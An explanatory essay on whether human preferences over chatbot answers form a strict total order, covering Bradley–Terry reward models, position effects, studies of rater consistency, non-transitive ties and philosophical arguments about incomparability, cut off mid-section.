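# Are human preferences over answers a strict total order?

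## What a strict total order is, and why a single score implies one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's opinions of their answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these comparisons, so that it gives any answer a single number, the score. Then they train the language model to write answers with high scores. Developers rely on comparisons because nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, but most people can say which of two explanations they find clearer.

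A strict total order is a ranking in which no two items share a place. Giving each answer a single score produces one, as long as no two scores are equal. If answer A scores 2, answer B scores 1 and answer C scores 0, then A ranks above B, B above C, and A above C. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Human preferences are not guaranteed to follow such an order. The question is whether they do, and what the score means if they do not.

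### From comparisons to scores

The usual unit of data is one prompt, two answers and one verdict. A rater, often a paid worker, reads both answers and marks the better one. The form of the verdict varies, as Lambert shows in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An early interface from the AI company Anthropic offered eight steps, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no middle step for a tie. Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, has a tie button. Most developers discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the other one, and both may be wrong.

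Some comparison datasets are derived from rankings or ratings. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, labelers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, according to the course lecture *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The UltraFeedback dataset began as ratings of single answers, and its pairs match the top-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. Pairs taken from a single ranking or rating scale cannot contradict each other, because the answers are already in order, so they can't show whether preferences are orderly. To test that, raters have to judge A against B, B against C and A against C separately.

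To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, remove the part that predicts the next word and attach a small layer that outputs one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a size range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The input is the prompt and one answer, so the score r(A) depends only on the prompt and A, not on B. A and B are compared only afterwards, using two scores that the model computed separately.

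The rule that connects the two numbers with the rater's verdict is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write P(A,B) for how often A wins when people compare A and B repeatedly. The model sets

$$P(A,B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) gives the right-hand form. With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the fraction is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73: A should win about 73 comparisons in a hundred. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, since only the gap counts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device.

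Training looks for the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. For each comparison the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

and developers average it over the dataset. In the example, a rater who picks A produces a loss of −ln 0.73 = 0.31. A rater who picks B produces −ln 0.27 = 1.31. The correction differs too. A training step raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a force equal to one minus the probability that the model had given to the verdict: 0.27 if the rater picked A, 0.73 if the rater picked B.

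Suppose raters compare A and B ten times and A wins seven. The total loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is ln(7/3), about 0.85, where the formula gives A a probability of winning of exactly 0.7. If A wins all ten, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. In practice, Lambert reports that most developers make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. When verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry rule, minimising this loss recovers the true scores, a result that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces through two decades of statistical work. The fit also produces scores when verdicts don't follow the rule, and the output doesn't show whether they did.

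### Four properties on three answers

Take the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" and three answers to it:

A: "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one."

B: "Lower the egg into boiling water, wait seven minutes, then cool it under the tap."

C: "That depends on the size of the egg and on how you like the yolk."

Write A ≻ B for "A is better than B". A rater's preference relation is the set of all ordered pairs in which she judges the first answer better than the second. If she likes A best and C least, her relation is {A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ≻ C}. It is a strict total order, because it has these four properties:

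- Irreflexivity: no answer is better than itself.
- Asymmetry: if A is better than B, then B is not better than A.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Connectedness: of any two different answers, one is better than the other.

Each of these properties can fail. A rater who sees two copies of answer A side by side may mark the left one as better, which violates irreflexivity. She may pick A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday, which violates asymmetry if both verdicts are in the set. She may prefer A to B for its two timings, B to C for its instructions, and C to A because C mentions the size of the egg. This cycle violates transitivity. Or she may like A best and decline to choose between B and C, so her relation is not connected.

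| Relation | Irreflexive | Asymmetric | Transitive | Connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ≻ C | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A ≻ A, A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ≻ C | no | no | yes | yes |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ A, A ≻ C, B ≻ C | yes | no | no | yes |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A ≻ B, A ≻ C | yes | yes | yes | no |

Two rows of the table have more than one "no" because the properties are not independent. Asymmetry implies irreflexivity, because under asymmetry, if A ≻ A held, then A ≻ A would not hold, which is a contradiction. Irreflexivity and transitivity together imply asymmetry, because if both A ≻ B and B ≻ A held, transitivity would give A ≻ A, which irreflexivity forbids. Three properties therefore suffice for the definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* lists asymmetry, transitivity and what it calls weak connectedness.

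Philosophers usually take asymmetry to be part of what "prefer" means, as the same entry notes. If a rater picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday, she has changed her mind, wavered or misread something; nobody would say that she thinks each answer is better than the other. Transitivity and connectedness are open to dispute. The entry retells an example by the philosopher George Schumm in which someone chooses between boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. He prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the other balls seem equal. He prefers box 2 to box 3 for the green ball alone, and box 3 to box 1 for the blue. Each preference has a sensible reason, but together they form a cycle. This can happen because seeming equal is not transitive: red ball 1 is prettier than red ball 2, yet both seem equal to red ball 3. Answers to a prompt also differ in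 several respects, such as accuracy, tone and length, so preferences over them could form a cycle in the same way.

If a rater compares each pair among three answers once, with no ties allowed, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of verdicts. Six of these are rankings and two are cycles. Someone who tossed a coin for every verdict would therefore produce a ranking three times in four, so one consistent triple is weak evidence that a rater has an order in mind.

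### Why a ranking and a score come to the same thing

A preference relation on a finite set of answers is a strict total order if and only if each answer A can be given a different score r(A) such that A ≻ B exactly when r(A) > r(B).

If every answer has a different score and the answer with the higher score is always preferred, then preference is a strict total order. No answer is preferred to itself, no two answers are each preferred to the other, and preference is transitive, because "greater than" has these properties for numbers. Preference is also connected, meaning that one of any two different answers is preferred, because their scores differ.

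We can also turn a strict total order into a score by counting how many answers each answer beats. If A ≻ B, then by transitivity A beats everything that B beats. A also beats B, and B does not beat itself, so A's count is higher by at least one. For any two different answers, one is preferred to the other, so no two counts are equal and the preferred answer always has the higher count. For the egg answers in the order A ≻ B ≻ C, the scores are 2, 1 and 0.

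In a cycle, the same count gives every answer a 1. No other scores work either, because matching all three verdicts would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), and so r(A) > r(A), which is impossible.

If two answers can share a score, the scores give a strict weak order, which is a ranking that allows ties as long as being tied is transitive. Ties in score are transitive because if B and C have the same score and C and D have the same score, so do B and D. The economics lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state the theorem that a relation on a finite set has a utility representation (economists' term for a score) if and only if it is a complete preference relation, where "complete" allows indifference. The restriction to finite sets doesn't matter here. Texts are finite strings of characters, so they can be numbered in a list, and every strict weak order on such a collection has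 a score, even if the list is infinite.

Infinitely many sets of scores give the same ranking, because only their order matters. For example, 2, 1, 0 and 50, 3, −8 rank the egg answers identically. The Bradley–Terry model restricts the choice of scores because the gap between two scores determines how often the higher-scored answer wins. A gap of 1 means a 73 percent win rate, and a gap of 47 means near certainty. The only freedom left is to add the same constant to every score, which doesn't change the gaps.

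This extra meaning adds a condition that verdicts can fail even when they rank the answers consistently. Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent of the time, and A beats C 90 percent of the time. These verdicts rank A first, B second and C third. The odds are 1.5 to 1 for A over B and for B over C. Because score gaps add, the odds multiply, so Bradley–Terry scores that fit these two pairs imply odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or 69 percent. No set of scores fits all three percentages. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that exact Bradley–Terry scores exist if and only if the logarithms of the odds sum to zero around every closed loop of answers. In the example, the sum is 0.41 + 0.41 − 2.20, which is −1.39. Preferences can therefore lack exact Bradley–Terry scores without containing a cycle, so evidence against the formula is not by itself evidence against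 the order.

A good fit also doesn't show that the order is the one developers wanted. If raters always chose the shorter answer, their choices would form a strict total order over answers of different lengths, and a reward model could learn it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* makes this point about habits such as preferring concise answers or familiar formats. Bradley–Terry scores fit these habits well, but the habits can reverse the judgment a rater would make after reading more carefully.

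Another reason RLHF needs more than a ranking is that a language model picks its answers partly at random, and training raises the average score of those answers, so the sizes of the scores matter. The classical justification for averaging is the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which covers choices between gambles and adds two conditions, continuity and independence, to completeness and transitivity. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, says that RLHF relies on this theorem but that essentially none of its conditions hold in RLHF: preferences drift, depend on framing, can be intransitive when the matter is complex, and have many dimensions. He gives no rates for these problems. Continuity and independence matter only for the averaging, since the existence of a ranking depends only on completeness and transitivity.

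### One verdict, one rater or a majority

Textbook lists of the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions usually start with transitivity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that if a first answer is preferred to a second and the second to a third, then the first is preferred to the third. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, say this holds "with high probability" and add that it is violated in practice. Neither formulation specifies what "preferred" refers to, and whether transitivity holds depends on that.

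A preference can refer to a single judgement, such as one rater picking A when shown A and B. With one judgement per pair and no tie button, asymmetry and connectedness hold automatically, and only transitivity can fail. The Bradley–Terry model allows cycles among such judgements. If the egg answers again have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A beats B with probability 0.73, B beats C with probability 0.73, and A beats C with probability 0.88. A rater who follows these probabilities and judges each pair once, independently, will produce a cycle about 13 percent of the time, even though her underlying scores stay in the same order.

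"Preferred" can also refer to one rater's choice probabilities, where P(A,B) is how often she would pick A over B if she judged the pair many times with no memory of earlier rounds. She then prefers A to B when P(A,B) is more than one half. If the position of the answers on the screen makes no difference, this relation is asymmetric, because P(A,B) and P(B,A) add up to one and cannot both exceed a half. Transitivity can fail, however, and defining it for probabilities takes some care. If a rater picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60 percent of the time, her choice probabilities form a cycle, yet three independent verdicts from her, one on each pair, will look like an ordinary ranking 72 percent of the time.

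The last relation is the majority relation, in which A is above B when more than half of the raters prefer A to B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows for this, since the agent who has a preference may be an individual or a collective. The majority relation can be a strict total order even when some raters' preferences are not. For example, if two raters rank the answers A ≻ B ≻ C and a third has the cyclic preferences A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A, the majority ranks them A ≻ B ≻ C. Raters whose individual preferences are all strict total orders can also produce a cyclic majority relation, which is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory.

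Reward models mix inconsistency within individual raters with disagreement between raters. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how developers train them on pooled comparisons from many crowdworkers. Suppose that A wins 70 percent of its comparisons with B in the pool. This could be because every rater picks A seven times in ten, or because seven raters in ten always pick A and the other three always pick B. The Bradley–Terry loss has its minimum at the same score gap, about 0.85, in both cases.

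## Whether a rater gives the same verdict twice

If raters as a group prefer answer A to answer B in 70 percent of comparisons, they may disagree with each other, or individual raters may change their own verdicts. Only asking the same raters to compare A and B again can separate these explanations. Few datasets allow this check, because developers rarely pay anyone to judge the same answers twice.

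Showing a rater two copies of one answer tests irreflexivity, and showing her the same pair again tests asymmetry. Violations of either property mostly come from how the preferences are measured, for example from a missing tie button or the order of the answers on the screen.

### Two copies of one answer

A rater who sees two copies of an answer and no tie button has to click on one of them. The dataset then contains A ≻ A because the interface required a choice. Testers of food and household products are familiar with this problem. The paired-preference standard from ASTM, an organisation that publishes test methods, requires an assessor in a forced choice to pick a sample, even if she picks at random.

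Some people report a preference between identical items even when they can declare a tie. Food researchers test for this by serving two identical samples, a "placebo pair", and counting how many people report a preference. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs*, a majority of consumers did. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, call it well established that a sizable proportion of people do so even when they can answer "no preference". One explanation is that people assume the tester wants a preference. These results probably overstate the problem for text, because readers can see that two sentences are the same, whereas two spoonfuls of the same soup can taste different.

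A reward model learns nothing from a rater's choice between two identical answers. Both copies get the same score, so the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, whichever copy the rater clicks. The training step pushes that score up and down by equal amounts. But identical pairs do show researchers how people choose when the answers give them no reason to prefer either one. The choice can depend on position, for example.

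### Opposite verdicts in opposite orders

A position effect takes one extra term in the Bradley–Terry model. Let d be the advantage, in units of score, of coming first. Then the log-odds that A wins are

$$r(A)-r(B)+d \ \text{ when A comes first,}\qquad r(A)-r(B)-d \ \text{ when A comes second.}$$

If r(A) − r(B) = 0.2 and d = 0.4, the log-odds that A wins are 0.6 when A comes first and −0.2 when it comes second, so A wins 65 percent of the time in the first case and 45 percent in the second. The answer that comes first is more likely to win in both cases, so the rater's choice probabilities violate asymmetry if we ignore the order. This happens whenever d is larger than the gap between the scores. With two copies of one answer, the gap is zero and the first copy wins 60 percent of the time. The log-odds then equal d, so identical pairs measure d directly.

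Researchers usually correct for position effects by counterbalancing, which means showing each pair equally often in both orders. The apparent gaps in the two orders, 0.6 and −0.2, then average to the true gap of 0.2. If researchers instead pool the verdicts and fit a model without the position term d, the estimated gap is slightly too small, at 0.19, because A wins 54.8 percent of the time rather than the 55.0 percent expected with no position effect. If A had always come first, the estimate would have been 0.6, three times the true gap. Randomising the order has the same effect as counterbalancing on average, though not for each pair.

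Counterbalancing does not make a single verdict more reliable. A rater with these probabilities who judges the pair once in each order, independently, contradicts herself 51 percent of the time. Without a position effect, she would still do so 50 percent of the time, because the two answers are so close. A verdict that changes with the order is therefore poor evidence of a position effect. To find one, researchers have to check whether raters who contradict themselves pick one position more often than the other.

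The order in which answers are shown affects people's verdicts, but only a little. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a set of human comparisons for training reward models, reports that annotators favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points. Without ties, that would be about 52.6 percent for the second answer and 47.4 percent for the first, and d would be roughly −0.1 for evenly matched answers. The paper suggests that annotators may favour what they read last, or that the stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

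Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomised the order of the models in *PRISM-X*, so they could rule out the second explanation. They invited back 530 people who had taken part in PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers. Each participant talked to four models side by side and then ranked them. The four positions received 24.1, 23.2, 24.1 and 28.6 percent of the first places. The odds of coming top were 1.19 times as high in the last position as in the first, a score advantage of about 0.17. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time in a dataset of 27,734 entries with randomised positions. Order affects model judges much more. Those in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) gave the same verdict after a swap in only 64.8 percent of comparisons.

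Individual raters can be biased by position even when their combined choices split evenly between left and right, because half may lean left and half right. Each of those raters is still more likely to contradict herself when the order of the answers changes. Measuring that requires repeated verdicts from the same person.

### The same comparison three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, tested whether raters repeat their verdicts. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries. A language model had written one answer with access to notes about the participant's life and the other without them. Participants chose among five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same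 answer as before in 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68 percent.

Participants repeated their verdict more often when the first one was stronger. Where they had called an answer much better, they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (74 percent). Where they had called it slightly better, they did so in 17 of 29 (59 percent). The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, because verdicts should flip less often when the scores are further apart. But the samples are small, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, running from 60 to 84 percent and from 41 to 74 percent. The intervals would be wider if they accounted for all the verdicts coming from ten people. Because of this difference, the researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" verdicts.

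The 24 pairs without agreement include changes from "slightly better" to "about the same", which don't violate asymmetry, so outright reversals make up at most 32 percent of all pairs. The study may also overstate raters' consistency, because a language model had screened the pairs for substantial differences and people probably waver more over similar answers.

Kirk and colleagues have far more participants, but they compare two ways of asking in one sitting rather than two occasions. Participants ranked the four models and also rated each conversation from 0 to 100. The ranking implied by the ratings had the same favourite as the explicit ranking in 68.8 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.57, which, without ties, means that about 79 percent of pairs were in the same order in both rankings. Forgetting can't explain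 much of the disagreement, since participants were judging conversations they had just finished.

Their general wishes looked steadier. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own statements from two years earlier about how an AI system should behave, and 92 percent agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. But agreeing with one's own words is easier than producing them again, and 47 percent of the participants edited the text when given the chance.

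People can also be consistent in judgements other than preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again, after a substantial delay and in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. This result isn't directly comparable with the 68 percent figure, because a one-point move on the memory study's five-point preference scale can turn a slight preference into a tie.

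### Ratings that move by 15 points or more

The most detailed case against stable preferences rests on ratings of single items. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the responses used in RLHF often don't reflect preferences at all. They searched two datasets for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. But ratings can change without changing the order of the answers. A rater in a bad mood may score everything 20 points lower than the day before and still rank every pair the same way.

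In PRISM, participants rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings by the same person on near-duplicate prompts. In 136 of these pairs, or 20 percent, the ratings differed by 15 points or more. For the median rater, the share of inconsistent pairs was 56 percent. In an appendix, they applied the same similarity threshold to a much wider pool and found that 24,138 of 43,933 pairs, or 55 percent, were inconsistent.

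Neither the 20 percent nor the 55 percent figure measures how often people contradict themselves. The search matched only prompts, and PRISM shows people several models' answers to one prompt. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one answer better, which is what the dataset was meant to record.

The strictest filter leaves 44 cases in which one person rated the same answer by the same model to the same prompt more than once. The ratings differ by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a correct explanation of whether burying a geocache is allowed 89 points and then 15. The researchers selected only repeats with inconsistent ratings, so these cases show that large swings happen but can't be used to estimate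 how often, as the researchers acknowledge.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by what they thought lay behind them:

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | 25 | The greeting at 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: she forms one on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, at 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: she misread or misused the scale | 4 | A reply that merely repeats the prompt, at 47 and 1 |
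| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, at 63 and 85 |

The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. The paper treats this pattern as support for the classification, but the researchers had used the type of content, and their own view of whether anyone could have a preference about it, to classify the cases. The ratings of the greeting may also have another explanation, because PRISM participants rated answers next to those of other models. The same "Hi there!" could look dull beside a warmer greeting and excellent beside a broken one, in which case the rater would have a preference that depends on the alternatives.

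The second dataset, PluriHarms, tests whether a rater's verdict changes with the wording. A hundred people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. Of the 281 pairs of ratings, 70.8 percent differed by at most 15 points, 12.5 percent by 16 to 30, and 16.7 percent by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to "override boron control systems" in a nuclear reactor and 0 to a request for a plan that involved "manipulating boron levels".

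The pooled figure hides a difference between the pairs. For two prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22 percent of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average ratings were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3, because the individual changes cancelled out. For the reactor prompts, 24 percent changed their rating by that much, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Adding raters wouldn't remove a shift like this, just as it wouldn't remove a position effect when A always comes first. The shift may not be an error, though, because one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably find "ignoring alarms" more alarming than the other wording.

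Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and that removing these raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive. But they measured inconsistency from the spread of a person's ratings rather than with a retest, dividing the variance of her ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of random selections from all of her ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts about self-harm also gets a high value on this measure. The 13-point difference may therefore partly reflect finer distinctions rather than unstable judgments.

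### Noise, construction or no preference

A rater who picks A on Monday and B on Thursday may have a stable preference that she expresses imperfectly. On this Bradley–Terry reading, her score for A stays above her score for B, but she sometimes picks B by chance. According to Ghafouri and colleagues' summary, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people build preferences when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant, rather than carrying complete preference orderings. They may choose one option yet rate the other higher. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were so weakly correlated that many of them seemed to have no opinion at all.

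The 68 percent agreement in the memory study fits more than one of these accounts. Suppose a rater chooses her favourite with probability 0.8 on every pair, each time independently. She agrees with herself 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. Suppose another rater always gives the same verdict on 36 percent of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. She agrees with herself on all of the first group and half of the second, which is 36 + 32 = 68 percent. The table gives the share of pairs on which all of a rater's verdicts agree.

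| Verdicts per pair | Favourite chosen with probability 0.8 on every pair | Certain on 36% of pairs, coin toss on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 52% | 52% |
| 4 | 41% | 44% |
| 10 | 11% | 36% |

If a rater judges each pair only two or three times, we can't tell whether she has a weak preference on every pair or no preference on most of them. Ten rounds could tell us, if she forgot her earlier verdicts between rounds, but no rater in these studies judged a pair that often.

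If a rater constructs her preference on the spot, her verdict should vary with the circumstances and stay the same when they stay the same. The reactor prompts and the mismatch between ratings and rankings in *PRISM-X* fit this account, although ordinary noise could produce part of the mismatch. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that unstable choices can carry information. They write that if an annotator picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts, this is a measurable weak preference, and training on it is defensible. They object to treating such a preference the same way as a coin toss, or as a verdict that depends on the wording or the order of the answers.

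One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that statisticians already have richer noise models, with separate parameters for each annotator and each item. The position term d is a small example. They grant this, but answer that a response with no information about values and a response that is informative only under a fixed wording need different treatment, not more parameters. They add that the inconsistency they found leans in one direction, which standard noise models handle badly. Given the doubts about their measure, this is the weaker part of their answer. The stronger part is that the data may not be enough to estimate the extra parameters. If A always comes first, no model can distinguish a score gap of 0.6 from a gap of 0.2 plus a position effect of 0.4. Similarly, one verdict per rater on each pair can't show how much that rater wavers.

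Another objection is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, and that they vary with wording and content. Age, education, politics and other traits also barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers couldn't easily fix the problem by screening out one group. But raters who pass a check can still be careless at other times, and a repeated greeting like "Hi there!" is a likely place for that. The four artifacts in their table look like lapses of this kind.

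Defenders of current practice can also point out that errors average out in a large pool. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbots' answers, repeatedly split the human verdicts into random halves, compared the results, and found a reliability of about 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement. So a pool can give nearly the same result twice even if its members often change their verdicts. This agreement doesn't settle what the result measures, because a habit that all raters share, such as reacting to a certain word, affects both halves.

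Repeating some items within a dataset would help and would cost little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5 to 8 percent of her items again, at least 20 items later. On a budget of $5,000 for 10,000 judgements, a 5 percent repeat rate adds $250. Ghafouri and colleagues consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough to estimate her consistency, which seems optimistic for two-way choices. Over 20 repeats, a rater who chose at random would agree with herself about 10 times, and one as consistent as those in the memory study about 14 times. Either count would typically vary by about 2 by chance, so repeats on this scale measure the consistency of the pool better than that of any one rater.

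Balancing the order of the answers restores asymmetry for choice probabilities, even for a rater who decides every verdict by tossing a coin. That rater has no preference between the two answers, but the forced choice still records one.

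## Ties and answers that cannot be compared

A rater who prefers neither of two answers violates connectedness. She may find them equally good, fail to see any difference between them, or see large differences and still find neither better overall. She would click the same tie button in each case, but the consequences for a score differ.

Equally good answers are the simplest exception to a strict order. If a prompt asks for a prime number below ten, "3" and "7" are both fully correct, and any answer better than one is better than the other. Ties of this kind are transitive, so equal scores represent them exactly. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes prompts with several correct answers. A reward model does well on them if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread among the correct answers.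 The benchmark therefore doesn't penalize small score differences between equally correct answers.

### Differences too small to notice

When a rater ties two answers because she can't see a difference, her ties need not be transitive. Luce (1956) gave the standard example in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. A person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups. The first has one cube's worth of sugar, and each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first.

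Someone who cuts a 600-word answer down to 100 words, one word at a time, produces 501 versions. Neighbouring versions seem equally good, but most readers would prefer one end of the series to the other.

Luce proposed a weaker structure, the semiorder, in which a rater notices a difference only above some threshold. On a finite set of answers, every semiorder has a score such that

$$A\succ B \ \text{ exactly when }\ r(A)>r(B)+1,$$

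as Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958. The threshold is 1 only because we are free to choose the units. If three answers score 0, 0.7 and 1.4, each ties with its neighbour, but the third beats the first. Strict preference is still transitive, because two gaps that each exceed 1 add up to more than 1. A rater with limited perception can therefore have a score, but a higher score no longer implies a preference. Even a ranking with ties is too strong an assumption for her.

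When crowd workers compare web pages, their ties are often not transitive. Hui and Berberich, in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, asked workers which of two pages was more relevant to a search query. For each of 12 queries, they collected at least three verdicts on each of the 66 pairs among 12 pages, once with a tie option and once without, and combined the verdicts by majority. With the tie option, 39 percent of verdicts were ties, and 75 percent of triples were consistent with a ranking that allows ties, compared with 96 percent consistent with a ranking when workers had to choose. Most of the inconsistent triples had two or more ties. If ties were transitive, all three pairs in any triple with two or more ties would be ties, but this was true of only 32 percent of such triples. Ties placed at random would have given about 18 percent.

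Most of these failures don't violate the transitivity of strict preference. Across the 12 queries, 530 of the 668 inconsistent triples have two ties and one preference, which a semiorder allows. The other 138, or 5 percent of all triples, do violate it. For example, page A may beat C and C beat B, while A only ties with B. Without the tie option, the share was 4 percent. So adding the option mainly showed that ties aren't transitive, while strict preferences stayed about as transitive as before. But each verdict combines several workers' judgments, so some ties may reflect disagreement rather than a difference too small to see. Ties cause similar problems in comparisons of arguments and in the verdicts of model judges.

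### When a small improvement changes nothing

A rater can also see the differences between two answers clearly and still find neither better. Take three answers to the question about boiling an egg:

A: "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one."

A+: "Seven minutes in boiling water for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one."

Answer D is friendly and runs to several paragraphs, explaining how the egg's size matters, why the white sets before the yolk, and how to peel the egg cleanly.

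The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang are among those who have used such cases in what philosophers call the small-improvement argument. For these answers, it has four premises:

1. Neither A nor D is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than D.
4. If A and D were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than D.

If A and D were equally good, A+ would be better than D by premises 2 and 4, which contradicts premise 3. So A and D are not equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better. No single score can represent this, because it would have to give A and D the same number. A+ scores higher than A, so it would then also score higher than D.

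Premise 2 is hard to deny, because the extra words tell the reader when to start counting. Premise 4 states what "equally good" means. The argument therefore depends on premises 1 and 3, which rest on the rater's sense that three useful words don't settle the choice between a quick answer and a patient one.

Philosophers disagree about what to call the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, while Chang gives them different meanings. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but holds that the two items may still be comparable. Applied to answers, her "chaining argument" starts with a terse answer so bad that it is clearly worse than D, and improves it in small steps until it becomes A. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an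 incomparable one, A and D are comparable too. Chang calls the relation between them parity. A single score can't represent parity or incomparability, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

Limited perception can produce the same pattern. Suppose A scores 0, D scores 0.9 and A+ scores 1.1, and the rater notices only gaps above 1. She prefers A+ to A but can't separate D from either. A further noticeable improvement, A++, would have to score more than 2.1, so she would prefer it to D. In any semiorder, a rater who can't separate two answers will prefer one of them after two noticeable improvements to it in a row. If she still declines to choose between A++ and D, a fixed threshold can't explain it. This test requires graded versions of one answer, which ordinary comparison data rarely contain.

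Another objection is that the comparison is vague rather than absent. "Better" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" does. If A and D are such a case, it is neither true nor false that A is better than D. Premise 1 is then indeterminate, and premise 3 may be too. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails for this reason. John Broome goes further and argues that supposed cases of incomparability are really cases of vagueness. His main premise, the collapsing principle, is that if it is false that D is better than A, and not false that A is better than D, then A is better than D. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, finds this principle dubious, and Gustafsson offers a counterexample.

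Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is compatible with vagueness, so she argues against vagueness separately. She says that we can settle whether a borderline bald man is bald by simply deciding to call him bald, but if we simply decide to call one of two careers better, the question of how they compare remains open. Gustafsson rejects her arguments against vagueness. Other philosophers hold that there is an exact ranking but that nobody can know it.

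### Several scores instead of one

Whether the comparison is vague or absent matters little for the mathematics of scores, because a set of rankings can represent either case. If "better" is vague, people can make it precise in several ways, for instance by fixing how much friendliness makes up for an extra paragraph. Each way gives a complete ranking. All of these rankings put A+ above A, but they differ in where they place D.

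Give each answer one score for a reader in a hurry and another for a reader who wants to understand:

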